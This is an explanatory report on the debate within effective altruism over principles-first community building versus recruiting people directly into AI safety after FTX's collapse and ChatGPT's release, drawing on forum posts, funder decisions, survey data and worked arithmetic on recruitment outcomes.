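# Principles-first versus AI-focused community building in effective altruism after FTX

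## What is the dispute about, and how did it arise?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The people who run its organisations disagree over how to recruit newcomers. Some want to teach the movement's general principles and let each person choose a problem to work on. Others want to recruit people straight into AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether or not those people care about EA. The disagreement sharpened after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's main donors, collapsed.

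In practice the choice often falls to a single university organiser, who can run either an EA group, which mostly holds discussions about how to compare the world's problems and what career to follow, or an AI safety group, which is more likely to offer technical courses, programming bootcamps and research projects. McCurdy (2023) wrote *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* for such organisers after advising many of them for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and admitted to being "fairly confused" about the answer. McCurdy treats the choice as a continuum, and much of it as a matter of the organiser's fit. A good EA organiser may know little about machine learning, and if that organiser keeps running the EA group, someone better suited may start the AI safety group.

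But the two kinds of group compete for people. McCurdy recalls that universities once had separate groups for career advice and for charitable giving, and that EA groups crowded out almost all of them. AI safety groups may now be doing the same to EA groups. In *Why You Should Become a University Group Organizer*, an advocate of EA groups writes that many have shrunk or closed, and attributes much of this to organisers leaving for AI safety groups. The writer bases this on conversations with other organisers, not a count.

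### Communities and fields

EA took shape at Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023), a hostile account, acknowledges that the movement's first concerns were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms. Members call such broad problems "cause areas". Global health and animal welfare are still cause areas, and AI safety and the prevention of catastrophic pandemics have joined them. These additions owe much to a concern with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many in the movement came to that concern through longtermism. MacAskill coined this name in 2017 for the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority (Steele, 2022, *Longtermism*).

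Community building is the outreach, groups, courses and conferences that bring people into a movement and support them there. Field building increases the people, skills and institutions devoted to one subject. Koehler (2023), in *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*, describes EA community building as investing in any cause only for as long as it looks like the way to do the most good. Someone building the field of AI safety has already settled on that cause, at least for the purposes of the job. An AI safety group loses a recruit if a member decides that pandemics matter more than AI, but a member of an EA group who decides this has used the group as its organisers intended.

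The two approaches that this report calls principles-first and AI-focused community building can be compatible. *Effective altruism as coordination and field incubation* presents EA as a place where people work out their values and then move on to whichever field suits them, so the movement supplies those fields with people. But this takes time and money, and a funder can always ask whether the same money would do more if it went directly to the field.

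A few organisations make most of these decisions. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and supports local groups. 80,000 Hours, where Koehler worked, gives career advice. It came out of EA and by 2023 ranked AI first among the world's problems. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of EA community building and a major funder of AI safety. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) is smaller and makes grants for community building and for work that spans several causes.

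Much of the debate is worded more generally than it needs to be. Participants talk of shifting effort from EA to its "constituent causes", which could mean global health or farmed animals as easily as AI. When an Open Philanthropy employee published *Update on cause area focus working group* in 2023, one reader asked whether the phrase mostly meant "AI safety", and it mostly did. Koehler observes that fear of an early AI catastrophe is a reason to do more field building in AI, but gives little reason to do more in other fields unless they overlap with AI.

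### FTX and ChatGPT

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, took up EA as a student and said he was making money to give it away. In early 2022 FTX's foundation launched the Future Fund, which made grants for AI safety and EA community building and had MacAskill among its advisers. FTX collapsed that November, leaving customers, investors and lenders short by more than $11 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). The Future Fund's team resigned within days. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. In September 2026 he asked the US Supreme Court to review the conviction, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

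The collapse of FTX hurt recruitment in both camps by removing a large source of money, since the Future Fund had paid for AI safety work as well as for EA groups. It also tied the movement's name to a fraud, which harmed recruiters who used that name more than those who didn't.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and millions of people could now see what AI systems could do. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Until then, a student who worried about AI had quite likely learned of the idea through EA or the neighbouring rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning and in AI, but now the student could read about it in a newspaper.

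Koehler draws two arguments for AI-focused work from these events. A field is easier to build around a subject that has gone mainstream, because professors and officials will listen. And if dangerous AI may arrive soon, slow work such as building a general movement has less time to produce results. The public attention also raised doubts among some AI-focused organisers. Jeyapragasan (2023), who had run both AI safety and effective altruism groups at leading American universities, favoured AI safety groups in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, but conceded that outreach might be worth much less once everyone was talking about the subject anyway.

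### An older argument

The argument for leaving EA out of the recruitment pitch predates FTX's collapse. Nanda (2022) argued in a February post, *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, that introductions to EA spent too long on moral philosophy. In Nanda's view, two claims are enough to justify most of what EA asks people to do: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the reader's lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Nanda worked on AI safety and had recently joined Anthropic, but wrote the post in a personal capacity.

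The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point that spring in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander 2022). He preferred that newcomers argue about whether we are all likely to die soon rather than whether anyone can foresee the effects of an action on the year 30,000. Claire Zabel, who led an Open Philanthropy team that funded community building, set out the institutional version of this argument in a July 2022 memo, which became public only eleven months later as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023).

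Student organisers had begun to act on such ideas too. *AI Safety University Groups*, a post written before the collapse, describes AI safety field building as a new area with many easy gains, and one that could reach people whom cause-neutral EA outreach would have missed. It also warns that clumsy efforts could give students a poor impression of AI safety, or make more of them want to speed up the development of unsafe AI. At Stanford, an organiser planned a separate group for the 2022–23 school year on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The plan, described in *The Tree of Life*, was to build a community far more effective at this work than Stanford's EA group, drawing on experiments already under way at Harvard and Georgia Tech.

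So FTX cannot have started the argument, and participants disagree about whether it did more than AI progress to push it forward. The report on the 2023 working group, which Open Philanthropy convened for leaders to discuss the question, lists the collapse, the advance of AI and the wider acceptance of AI risk without ranking them. One commenter, who had argued for separate AI safety institutions before the collapse, replied that FTX was "a minor influence" compared with the growth of interest in AI. Koehler likewise thought that damage to EA's reputation gave some reason to shift resources "but not a strong one", and counted the mainstreaming of AI risk as a strong one. On the other side, *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* goes well beyond concern about reputation and treats the collapse as a reason to reconsider whether expanding EA does good at all. If the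 movement can help to produce a Bankman-Fried, a larger movement might do more harm.

*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a later essay on the EA Forum, considers another, more charitable explanation, that the organisations had always judged their success mainly by how many people moved into AI careers and had simply become honest about it. The essayist thinks this assumes what it needs to prove, because if the aim was for people to do the most good, all things considered, then it mattered that they reached AI safety by their own reasoning.

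I think the dates suggest that AI progress was the larger cause. The earlier arguments were already about it, and it explains why the favoured alternative to an EA group was an AI safety group rather than a group for pandemics or global health. The FTX scandal could explain why people dropped the EA name, but not that choice. FTX probably made leaders more willing to question a recruiting model that had seemed to work, though it is hard to say how much more, because the two shocks came within weeks of each other.

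### Cause, message and name

Participants often conflate the questions of which cause matters most, which message works best for recruitment, and which name an organisation should use, but answering one does not settle the others.

People's views on which cause matters most need not determine which kind of community building they support. McCurdy gives organisers who already think that AI safety may be the most important problem reasons to run an EA group, including that EA groups also produce AI safety researchers. A commenter on the working group's report, who mostly favoured causes with nearer-term benefits, nevertheless welcomed more support for AI safety groups and liked the idea of a separate AI conference, which might leave the other conferences to people with other interests.

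There is little good empirical evidence about which message recruits best. Organisers of a group at the University of British Columbia hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety, and their events drew more than 30 people on average in the first academic year. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that the effect on those students' careers was unclear. High attendance shows that the message attracts students, but it doesn't establish that they should work on AI safety rather than malaria, and it is weak evidence that they will still be working on the problem in ten years.

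The name "effective altruism" was deliberate branding. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts how MacAskill and more than a dozen colleagues chose it after two months of polling and debate, from a shortlist of 15 that included "Effective Utilitarian Community". Their successors could in principle choose another name. By the time of the discussion under *Effective altruism is no longer the right name*, some people in the movement were reportedly trying to use only the initials.

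An organisation can change its label without changing what it teaches, and vice versa. A member of the EA group in New York, commenting on the working group's report, said that people were conflating two plans. Established EA organisations could run new programmes on existential risk under their old name, or new organisations without the EA name could replace them. Both plans would move effort towards AI, but the commenter feared that the second would throw away infrastructure that had taken years to build.

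Few people in 2023 wanted either approach to disappear. Jeyapragasan would have put additional money into AI safety groups while keeping EA groups going. McCurdy's rough sketch of the next year or two had well-staffed AI safety groups at the 5 to 15 universities strongest in AI, and EA groups at those universities and others. Most of the 2023 working group also favoured shifting somewhat towards particular causes while continuing to support EA outreach. The disagreement was about how much to shift. Koehler guessed that a "modest" reallocation away from EA was right, Zabel wanted a "medium-sized" one, and MacAskill, replying to Koehler, wanted a "significant" one, but none of them gave a number.

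## What does "principles-first" mean in practice?

When Zach Robinson became CEA's chief executive in February 2024, he found that longer-serving staff disagreed about what a "principles-first" approach to EA meant. He published his own account that August. In his view, EA is bigger than any one cause, and its value lies in asking how best to help others and offering principles for working out an answer. CEA would promote those principles and look after a community of people who take them seriously. It would still do some work on particular causes, but not as its main focus.

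Robinson's four principles include scope sensitivity and impartiality. Scope sensitivity means caring about how many lives an action affects, so a programme that saves a thousand people matters far more than one that saves ten, even if the ten make a better story. Impartiality means not favouring people because they are nearby or similar to oneself, so an impartial donor in Boston gives a sick child in Malawi the same weight as a sick child in Boston. Impartiality applies only to what the donor has chosen to devote to helping others, so it doesn't forbid spending more on one's own children.

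Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that time and money are limited, so doing one good thing means leaving another undone. CEA's events team faces a tradeoff when it chooses between another general EA conference and a summit for specialists in one cause. Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending what one already believes. An animal welfare campaigner with this mindset would drop a favourite tactic if good evidence showed that it didn't work.

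*Core EA principles*, a web page by the Centre for Effective Altruism, lists the same four principles, along with a second list of tools in which CEA has somewhat less confidence. One of these tools is expected value, by which a 10% chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving five for certain, because it saves ten on average. None of these principles or tools names a cause, but scope sensitivity and expected value together give great weight to small chances of enormous disasters, as Nanda's argument did. People who accept the principles are therefore more likely than most to come to worry about AI, though that depends on how probable they think a catastrophe is and whether they think anyone can prevent it.

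EAIF adopted the same label with a different emphasis. Parikh and Zhang (2023) proposed that the fund support people who are trying to find the actions that do the most good "from a scope-sensitive and impartial welfarist view". Welfarism holds that what ultimately matters is how well lives go for those who live them. Another EAIF post, from December 2023, described such people as willing to improve the world impartially, without presupposing particular empirical beliefs such as when human-level AI will arrive or whether shrimp are sentient. The writer later asked readers not to treat that line as a definition. Still, it makes explicit what Robinson's list does not, that a principles-first project may expect newcomers to share certain values and habits of thought but should not expect them to believe already that AI will soon transform the world. An AI safety group can reasonably start from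 that belief.

### Hard cases for a funder

EAIF needed a rule because it had been funding a very wide range of projects. Since the start of 2020 it had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million, and over the years it had funded local EA groups, AI safety retreats and early-stage global health work. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, the organisation that runs EAIF, found it hard to tell whether the fund was doing well. Its managers had to decide, for instance, how a career spent on present-day problems compared with one spent on the long-term future.

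Parikh and Zhang tested the narrower scope on hypothetical applications, all of which the fund would previously have considered. This is a selection:

| Hypothetical application | Amount | Within the new scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Research organisation that compares causes and assists a few donors | $500,000 | Yes |
| National coordinator for EA Colombia | $12,000 | Yes |
| Student magazine on topics like biosecurity and factory farming, for readers outside EA | $9,000 | Yes |
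| EA group for professionals in a US technology hub | $45,000 | Unclear |
| Housing for 15 students on summer internships in EA hubs | $40,000 | Unclear |
| Fundraising in Singapore for global health charities | $170,000 | No |
| Think-tank programme for a biology student, on how intelligence agencies monitor risks | $6,000 | No |

The fund would also refuse an introductory website on AI safety, a local AI safety or animal welfare group, and a university society for global health. Parikh thought many of these projects might still be very worthwhile, but they would not qualify because they had settled on a cause before anyone joined. The magazine qualifies because it covers several problems, and it doesn't need to use the EA name. 80,000 Hours also qualifies despite ranking AI first, so a project can recommend a cause and still count as principles-first.

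A rule that treats all causes alike can still hurt some more than others. EAIF planned to send AI safety projects to the Long-Term Future Fund, a sister fund for longtermist work, and animal projects to the Animal Welfare Fund. But one commenter pointed out that the corresponding fund for global health mostly made large grants to established organisations and was not taking applications. A student global health society would therefore have lost a possible funder without gaining another. Someone on the EA Funds side, speaking personally, agreed that the lack of an open global health fund was the most important short-term problem with the plan.

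The technology hub is the hardest case on the list. Parikh and Zhang thought the Long-Term Future Fund should pay for this professionals' group if it ended up mostly about AI safety, and that EAIF should pay if it discussed EA more broadly. But a funder has to decide before the group has met, and people who work in technology may well prefer to talk about AI.

"Mostly about AI" could also describe two very different groups. In one, the organiser schedules a talk on AI every week. In the other, members spend months comparing causes and most of them conclude that AI matters most. The organiser of the first group has settled the question for its members, so that group belongs with the Long-Term Future Fund. The second group did what EAIF hoped people would do, and it would be odd to withdraw its funding because of the answer its members reached.

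A commenter on Robinson's post proposed a rule that would separate these cases: nobody who claims to be principles-first should judge community builders by which causes their recruits choose. The commenter thought that funders who want more people working on existential risk may pay for that, but should say so instead of presenting it as general EA.

Most of the signs of success that Parikh suggested for EAIF would fit this rule. They include how many people use EA principles to make large decisions in their lives, and how many can explain the main disagreements between people who prioritise the long-term future and people who prioritise the present. A member who could explain those disagreements would count in the fund's favour whether they went on to work on AI or malaria. These signs would be harder to measure than job changes, and Parikh offered them as things that should improve if the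 fund was working well, not as targets.

### Why not principles only?

CEA cannot avoid favouring some causes, and Robinson did not want it to try. He wrote that its work should be principles-first but not "principles only". EA exists to do good as well as to discuss it, and people learn to compare problems by practising on real ones. Choosing which ones to use as examples gives some causes more attention than others.

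CEA's introductory course is an example of the principles-first approach. In the first three weeks, participants read about global health, to see how much more good some actions do than others, and about animal welfare, to practise extending empathy to very different beings. The next three weeks cover longtermism, the risks of AI and the thesis that this may be the most important century in history. The last weeks encourage participants to think for themselves and introduce some less common causes. Participants read much more about AI than about causes such as criminal justice reform, though the course does not tell them to work on AI.

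The EA Global conferences favoured existential risk more heavily. In 2023, 33% of the content on their three main stages dealt with matters that cut across causes, such as how to choose between them, how to build skills and how to grow the movement. The other 67% dealt with particular causes. Robinson reports that 64% of this cause-specific content was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. To get each cause's share of the whole programme, one multiplies by 0.67:

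- existential risk: 0.67 × 64% ≈ 43%
- global health and development: 0.67 × 21% ≈ 14%
- animal welfare: 0.67 × 15% ≈ 10%

Quoting the 64% alone makes the conferences look more lopsided than they were. Still, existential risk got more main-stage time than all the cross-cause material, and nearly twice as much as global health and animal welfare combined. The split leaves out meetups and workshops away from the main stages, and including them would raise the cross-cause share. It also doesn't separate AI from other existential risks within the 43%.

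In 2024 CEA went further and gave its EA Global conference in the San Francisco Bay Area the theme of global catastrophic risks. The reasons included the priorities of CEA's funder, the interests of the event's usual attendees, and a wish to experiment. CEA dropped the theme for the 2025 event. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

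CEA is closer to neutral about who may take part. Staff assessing EA Global applications consider how well people understand the principles and act on them, and they accept applicants with unusual causes who can make a case for their work. The EA Forum's moderators do not approve or reject posts based on which cause the posts favour. Someone working on an obscure problem can therefore get into the conference and argue for it there, but will probably hear little about it from the main stage.

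### Are the principles too vague?

One commenter under Robinson's post doubted that the four principles committed CEA to anything. The commenter wrote that they were "more like applause lights than practical statements of intent", meaning phrases that win approval without indicating what will happen. Recognising tradeoffs sounded to the commenter like something people do anyway, and scope sensitivity like part of impartiality. CEA had also held the same principles for years, so the commenter found it hard to see why restating them should lead anyone to expect improvement.

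Robinson answered that someone can follow one principle without following another. He thought that the Gates Foundation's work on American schools was probably scope-sensitive but not impartial. It uses data to improve education as much as possible, but it seems to concentrate on the United States because Gates lives there. Animal sanctuaries seem impartial but not scope-sensitive, since they care for many species but help far fewer animals per dollar than campaigns to change how companies treat farm animals. The critic objected that focusing on the animals people happen to see is a kind of partiality. That weakens the sanctuary example, but the Gates example is still enough to show that someone can be scope-sensitive without being impartial.

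Another reader defended Robinson, arguing that EA's existing courses, discussions and norms already spell out the principles in detail, and that Robinson was only naming what they had in common. The critic replied that none of that material would help anyone predict what CEA would do.

The critic is right that the four principles only loosely predict what CEA will do. Someone who knew only the principles could guess that CEA would not hold a conference on fundraising for opera houses, but not whether existential risk would fill a tenth of the programme or half of it. When Robinson explained how CEA makes such choices, he also had to cite staff opinions, funders' priorities and the judgement of people who have thought hard about comparing causes. Courses and admissions rules make the principles more concrete, because outsiders can read them and check whether CEA follows them. But CEA could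 double or halve the weeks on AI in its course without breaking any of the four principles.

The approach does rule some things out. In *Stewardship* (2025), a strategy for the following two years, Robinson and Oscar Howie committed CEA to staying principles-first "rather than becoming an AI org" or reorganising itself around other specific causes. CEA could visibly break that commitment, for example by admitting only people who work on AI to all its conferences. EAIF's list of applications is even more useful, because an organiser can compare a proposal with it and make a fair guess at whether EAIF would fund it.

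### Openness and equal time

An organisation can be open to every cause without giving each one the same amount of attention. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill gives the example of Y Combinator, an investor that funds and advises start-ups in batches. Y Combinator looks for the companies that will make the most money, in any sector. MacAskill estimates that about 90% of its recent companies have focused on AI, although the only primary source he could find put the share at over 50% for the winter 2024 batch. Either figure supports the argument that an unbiased search will select many AI projects if AI offers the best opportunities.

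On this reasoning, the 43% at EA Global does not by itself show whether CEA had followed its principles or abandoned them. The comparison with Y Combinator is less helpful for judging which, because an investor that picks the wrong sector eventually loses money and so has a reason to notice and change course. A movement that puts too much effort into one cause may never find out, particularly when that cause is preventing a catastrophe that might not have happened anyway.

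Robinson saw a related danger in relying on experts. CEA could cite surveys of the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of people who run community-building organisations, to justify more emphasis on existential risk. It might then invite more people who work on existential risk to the next forum, and their answers would seem to confirm the original choice. But he also opposed simply copying the whole community's priorities, partly because its members have not all thought equally hard about what to prioritise. He was willing to treat their views, weighted by how much thought they had given the question, as one piece of evidence among many.

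MacAskill supported the principles-first approach but suspected that some people used the phrase as cover for promoting the same familiar causes. He thought people who follow the principles should expect their priorities to change if the world changes a great deal, but that it would be a mistake for everyone in EA to stake everything on AI. A conference that gave global health, animal welfare, AI and pandemics a quarter of the programme each, year after year, would treat those four causes equally but leave no room for a fifth, however strong the case for it became.

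## What is the case for recruiting people directly into AI safety?

Many of the people working on existential risk in 2022 had first taken up EA, then longtermism, and only then AI or pandemics. In her July 2022 memo, which gave her own view and not Open Philanthropy's, Zabel argued that new recruits could skip the first two steps. Someone who believes that AI may soon kill everyone has enough reason to try to prevent it, whatever they think of moral philosophy.

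Zabel asked her readers to imagine waking up with no memory of EA and then learning that dangerous technologies might arrive within years. In her view, they would want help quickly and would probably just tell people about the danger, rather than first teach them to care about distant generations in the hope that they would go on to worry about AI. She thought the longer route had made more sense a decade earlier, when AI was less impressive and fewer credible people were warning about it.

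Her alternative message was that you and the people you love might die because a small group is being reckless with technology. She hoped it would reach people who are sympathetic to EA but find it too philosophical, or who don't see themselves as do-gooders. One such person, a researcher who replied to the memo, had made preventing an AI catastrophe their life's work, but cared far more about friends and family than about strangers and would happily hire someone who was interested only in the mathematics. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, a later post, argues that most of the work longtermists favour doesn't need a longtermist justification.

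Zabel also thought it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA while expecting them to end up working on one particular cause. A recruiter who wants AI researchers can avoid this by saying so. But one commenter pointed out that recruiters can also mislead people by persuading them with arguments that the recruiters themselves don't find the most convincing. A longtermist who talks only about the danger to the listener's family should at least be open about having other reasons.

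Another commenter pointed out that fear for one's family is a reason to prevent anything that might kill them, including a nuclear war that 10% of humanity survives. Unlike longtermism, this fear gives people no special reason to care about the difference between such a war and extinction, so the message might produce campaigners against nuclear weapons as easily as AI researchers. Recruiters can avoid this problem by talking about AI specifically, which a third commenter thought would also appeal more to experienced professionals than existential risk in general.

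Zabel was most worried by the counterargument that she knew relatively few people working full-time on these risks who had come for that reason alone, though by 2023 she thought this was less true. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* raises a similar doubt about people outside the field. Some of those it quotes understood AI safety as keeping satanic symbols out of generated advertisements, or protecting vulnerable teenagers from chatbots. The writer thinks that without some version of EA or longtermism, it is hard to make such people as convinced as employers may want.

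### The evidence from MIT

Jeyapragasan bases *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* mostly on his experience helping to run AI safety programmes at MIT. He assumes that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good, so he compares AI safety groups and EA groups only by how much they do for AI safety. A student who goes from an EA group into malaria work therefore doesn't count in the EA group's favour, but would for someone who thinks malaria matters as much as AI.

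MIT's AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as its EA programmes, with what Jeyapragasan describes as similar levels of outreach. The ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds and accomplishments. The AI safety programmes attracted around two dozen students who had done very well in international competitions or had significant research experience, while the EA programmes attracted very few. Graduate students and professors were also more interested in AI safety groups than in groups for EA or existential risk. Jeyapragasan believed that Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen similar patterns, with slightly lower ratios. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon also reported strong interest in AI safety there, and little overlap between the people attending AI safety and EA events.

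All this is one organiser's account of early signs. Jeyapragasan gives the ratio but not the number of applications behind it. Students chose which programme to apply to, so nobody can tell whether the same student would have done better in the other one. The AI safety programmes may also have had better organisers or seemed newer, and ChatGPT came out during that academic year, which must have made some students curious. He also doesn't report what careers the applicants went into. He acknowledged that AI safety groups had not been active long enough to show whether promising early signs would turn into long-term impact.

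It is easier to believe that the ratio is higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds than to believe any exact figure. A course on AI will attract students who already know about AI, so it is a good way to find them.

### How much better would an EA applicant have to be?

If five people apply to the AI safety programme for every one who applies to the EA programme, the average EA applicant has to be worth five times as much for the EA programme to match it. This is less demanding than it sounds, because most applicants to either programme will never work on AI safety. What matters is how many enter the field and stay there:

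long-term workers = applicants × share who enter AI safety × share of those who stay

Suppose the AI safety programme has 100 applicants, 10% of them enter the field, and half of those stay. That gives 100 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 5 long-term workers. The table compares this with an EA programme that has 20 applicants. The figures are invented, except for the ratio of applicants between the two programmes, which is Jeyapragasan's.

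| EA programme, 20 applicants | Enter AI safety | Stay | Long-term workers | How much more each must contribute to match the AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as the AI programme | 10% | 50% | 1 | 5 times |
| More enter | 20% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 times |
| More enter and more stay | 20% | 80% | 3.2 | about 1.6 times |
| Many more enter and more stay | 40% | 80% | 6.4 | about 0.8 times |
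| Fewer enter, because some choose other causes, but more stay | 5% | 80% | 0.8 | 6.25 times |

If EA applicants are four times as likely to enter AI safety and clearly more likely to stay, the EA programme comes out ahead even if its recruits are slightly less productive. If many of them choose global health instead, it falls further behind than the raw application numbers suggest. But the last row assigns no value to their work in global health, which follows from Jeyapragasan's assumption rather than from what happened at MIT.

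Counting applications also overstates the advantage when a programme runs out of places. Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group that published its results for 2025–26, received 150 applications for its autumn technical course and accepted about 58. The organisers later concluded they had turned away several great applicants for lack of capacity. If the imaginary AI safety programme could take only 40 of its 100 applicants and chose them at random, it would produce two long-term workers instead of five. An EA recruit would then have to contribute only twice as much. With good selection, the multiple would be between two and five.

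The comparison also depends on what recruits would have done otherwise. If three of the AI programme's five long-term workers would have found the field without it, while the EA programme's one worker would not, the break-even figure again falls from five to two. AI safety groups could easily have this problem, since they attract students already interested in AI.

### Knowledge, habits and motives

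Jeyapragasan had other reasons for preferring AI safety groups. Organisers have to understand AI alignment to lead discussions about it, which prepares them for a job in research or policy. This may appeal to students who don't want to spend their careers on recruitment. EA organisers learn useful general skills but have more left to learn before they can work in AI safety. Weronika Żurek, who moved from organising an EA community to AI safety field building, calls that path "long and bumpy" in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). She writes that even a junior field builder needs to know the field's organisations, people and strategic debates, and she relied on a six-month fellowship to learn them.

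Subject knowledge helps with professors too. The Georgia Tech organisers met about eight new professors during the year, and reported that at least six faculty members had verbally agreed to contribute to an AI safety research centre. Jeyapragasan says that paying student organisers or renting offices also looks less odd when a group doesn't present itself as altruistic. He thought that recent scandals had made the EA name less attractive, though less so among students than he had expected.

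Jeyapragasan argues that students can learn many of EA's habits of thought in an AI safety group. Its members have to choose between alignment research, government policy, work inside AI companies, and field building. To choose well, they have to compare how much each option would reduce the risk, and change course if the evidence changes. His impression, held with low confidence, was that the most involved students were asking how to reduce existential risk as much as possible, rather than which part of the problem was most intellectually stimulating.

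But he conceded that the AI safety groups he knew had put less emphasis on truth-seeking, and that emphasizing it felt slightly unnatural there. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, had a similar worry that the wider shift from longtermism to talk of catastrophic risks might bring in more resources but make the community's thinking somewhat worse. Jeyapragasan's reply works for choices within AI safety, but a student could become very good at comparing ten ways to reduce AI risk without ever asking whether AI deserves a whole career, and an AI safety group has little reason to raise that question.

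Whether recruits need altruistic motives is a harder question. Jeyapragasan had the impression that many, perhaps most, people working full-time on AI risk were not mainly motivated by concern for strangers or future generations. If so, recruiters who insist on that motive turn useful people away. But he also worried that less altruistic recruits might leave once they considered how small their chance of making a difference was. Suppose a career in AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, which matters a great deal to someone who cares about everyone equally. Someone who cares only about staying alive has little reason to turn down a better-paid job for a one-in-a-million improvement in their own chances.

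Few people are that selfish, and many have other reasons to stay, such as liking the work or their colleagues. Żurek thinks that fellowships which admit people less committed to the mission may lose more of them afterwards, but could also make more of a difference if those people stay. Committed altruists might well have found the field on their own, so admitting less committed people may be worthwhile even if some of them leave.

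### Career outcomes

More is known about what influences careers than when Jeyapragasan wrote, but little of the evidence compares the two kinds of group. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports a 2023 survey by Bergal's team at Open Philanthropy, which funds many of these programmes. The 329 respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 82 respondents (25%) named a university group, more than named anything else. 80,000 Hours came next with 66, and 38 named the EA Global conferences or the smaller EAGx events.

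This is good evidence that student groups can affect careers, but Bergal does not separate EA groups from AI safety groups. The other common answers came largely from EA. Respondents named programmes specific to AI safety much less often, with six naming the research fellowship now called MATS and five naming an online AI safety course. Those programmes were young in 2023, so the low numbers may only reflect their age. The survey also missed everyone who had attended a group and then gone into something else.

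Bergal also gives individual stories that support both approaches. Adam, who already thought superintelligence would be frightening, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety team. He made most of his close friends there, met the head of the research organisation Redwood at a retreat, and now works at Redwood. Catherine, who might not have signed up for an AI safety course at first, joined Oxford's EA group and argued about AI with friends she made there. She then did two AI fellowships and applied for a job at Open Philanthropy.

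The Georgia Tech group, which recruits people directly into AI safety, admitted more than 150 people to its introductory courses in 2025–26 and placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships or full-time jobs. Its organisers call this an outlier year. These figures don't give a placement rate, because some of those placed may have joined earlier. About half of the participants finished the technical course, compared with 85% for the policy course. A more demanding programme for building technical skills did worse, with only two of the roughly 40 people who joined still working with the group.

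The organisers also noticed that nearly everyone who won a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in AI safety, had shown interest early on. The group may mainly have found people who were already heading into the field. But at least one member credits the group with the introduction to existential risk that led to full-time work in the field.

Retention looks better among people who reach a research fellowship. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed 72 alumni in 2024 and found that 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were working independently. *Where do AI safety fellows go* examined 647 online profiles from nine fellowships and estimated that around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. Christopher Clay, who did the analysis, called the result directional. He judged quickly what counted as AI safety work and could include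 only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. People who had left the field might well have removed the fellowship from their profiles.

MATS (2026) analysed a later survey with 123 respondents and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because successful alumni are more likely to answer. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, a phrase that could cover many kinds of job.

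Even an accurate retention rate would not show how much a fellowship had changed people's careers. MATS made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, so most of those it chose probably had good prospects anyway. A fairer test would compare the careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed out, a few years later. A university could run a similar test by randomly assigning students who are happy to take either its EA course or its AI safety course.

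### Could recruitment speed up dangerous AI?

Some recruits will use what they learn to make AI systems more powerful (capabilities work). Commenters under Jeyapragasan's post knew of people who took capabilities jobs after AI safety programmes because they could not find safety jobs or did not want them. Jeyapragasan thought that past writing and field building on alignment had sped up AI significantly, and had possibly done more for capabilities than for safety.

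He still expected new recruitment to do good. Because so many people were already rushing into AI, he thought a programme might be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten typical capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. A commenter on the post guessed that university groups were doing far better, with about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers. The commenter did not really trust this number, and another thought it too optimistic.

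The reasoning depends on capabilities researchers already outnumbering safety researchers. A commenter on Bergal's post gave an example with invented numbers, in which a programme adds 500 people each to a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and a field of 1,000 safety researchers. Capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. MATS has done much better than an even split. Only 1.4% of the alumni in its 2024 survey worked on capabilities, and someone at MATS commented that the more recent ratio of safety to capabilities jobs is 8:1.

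A better ratio does not always reduce risk, however. If safety researchers mainly need time, even 5% faster progress towards dangerous systems could outweigh the benefit of having more of them. The ratio also gives every recruit equal weight, when one person who founds a major AI company could matter more than a thousand others. Another commenter on Bergal's post argued that concern about existential risk had helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that recruitment had probably done more harm than good once those companies were counted.

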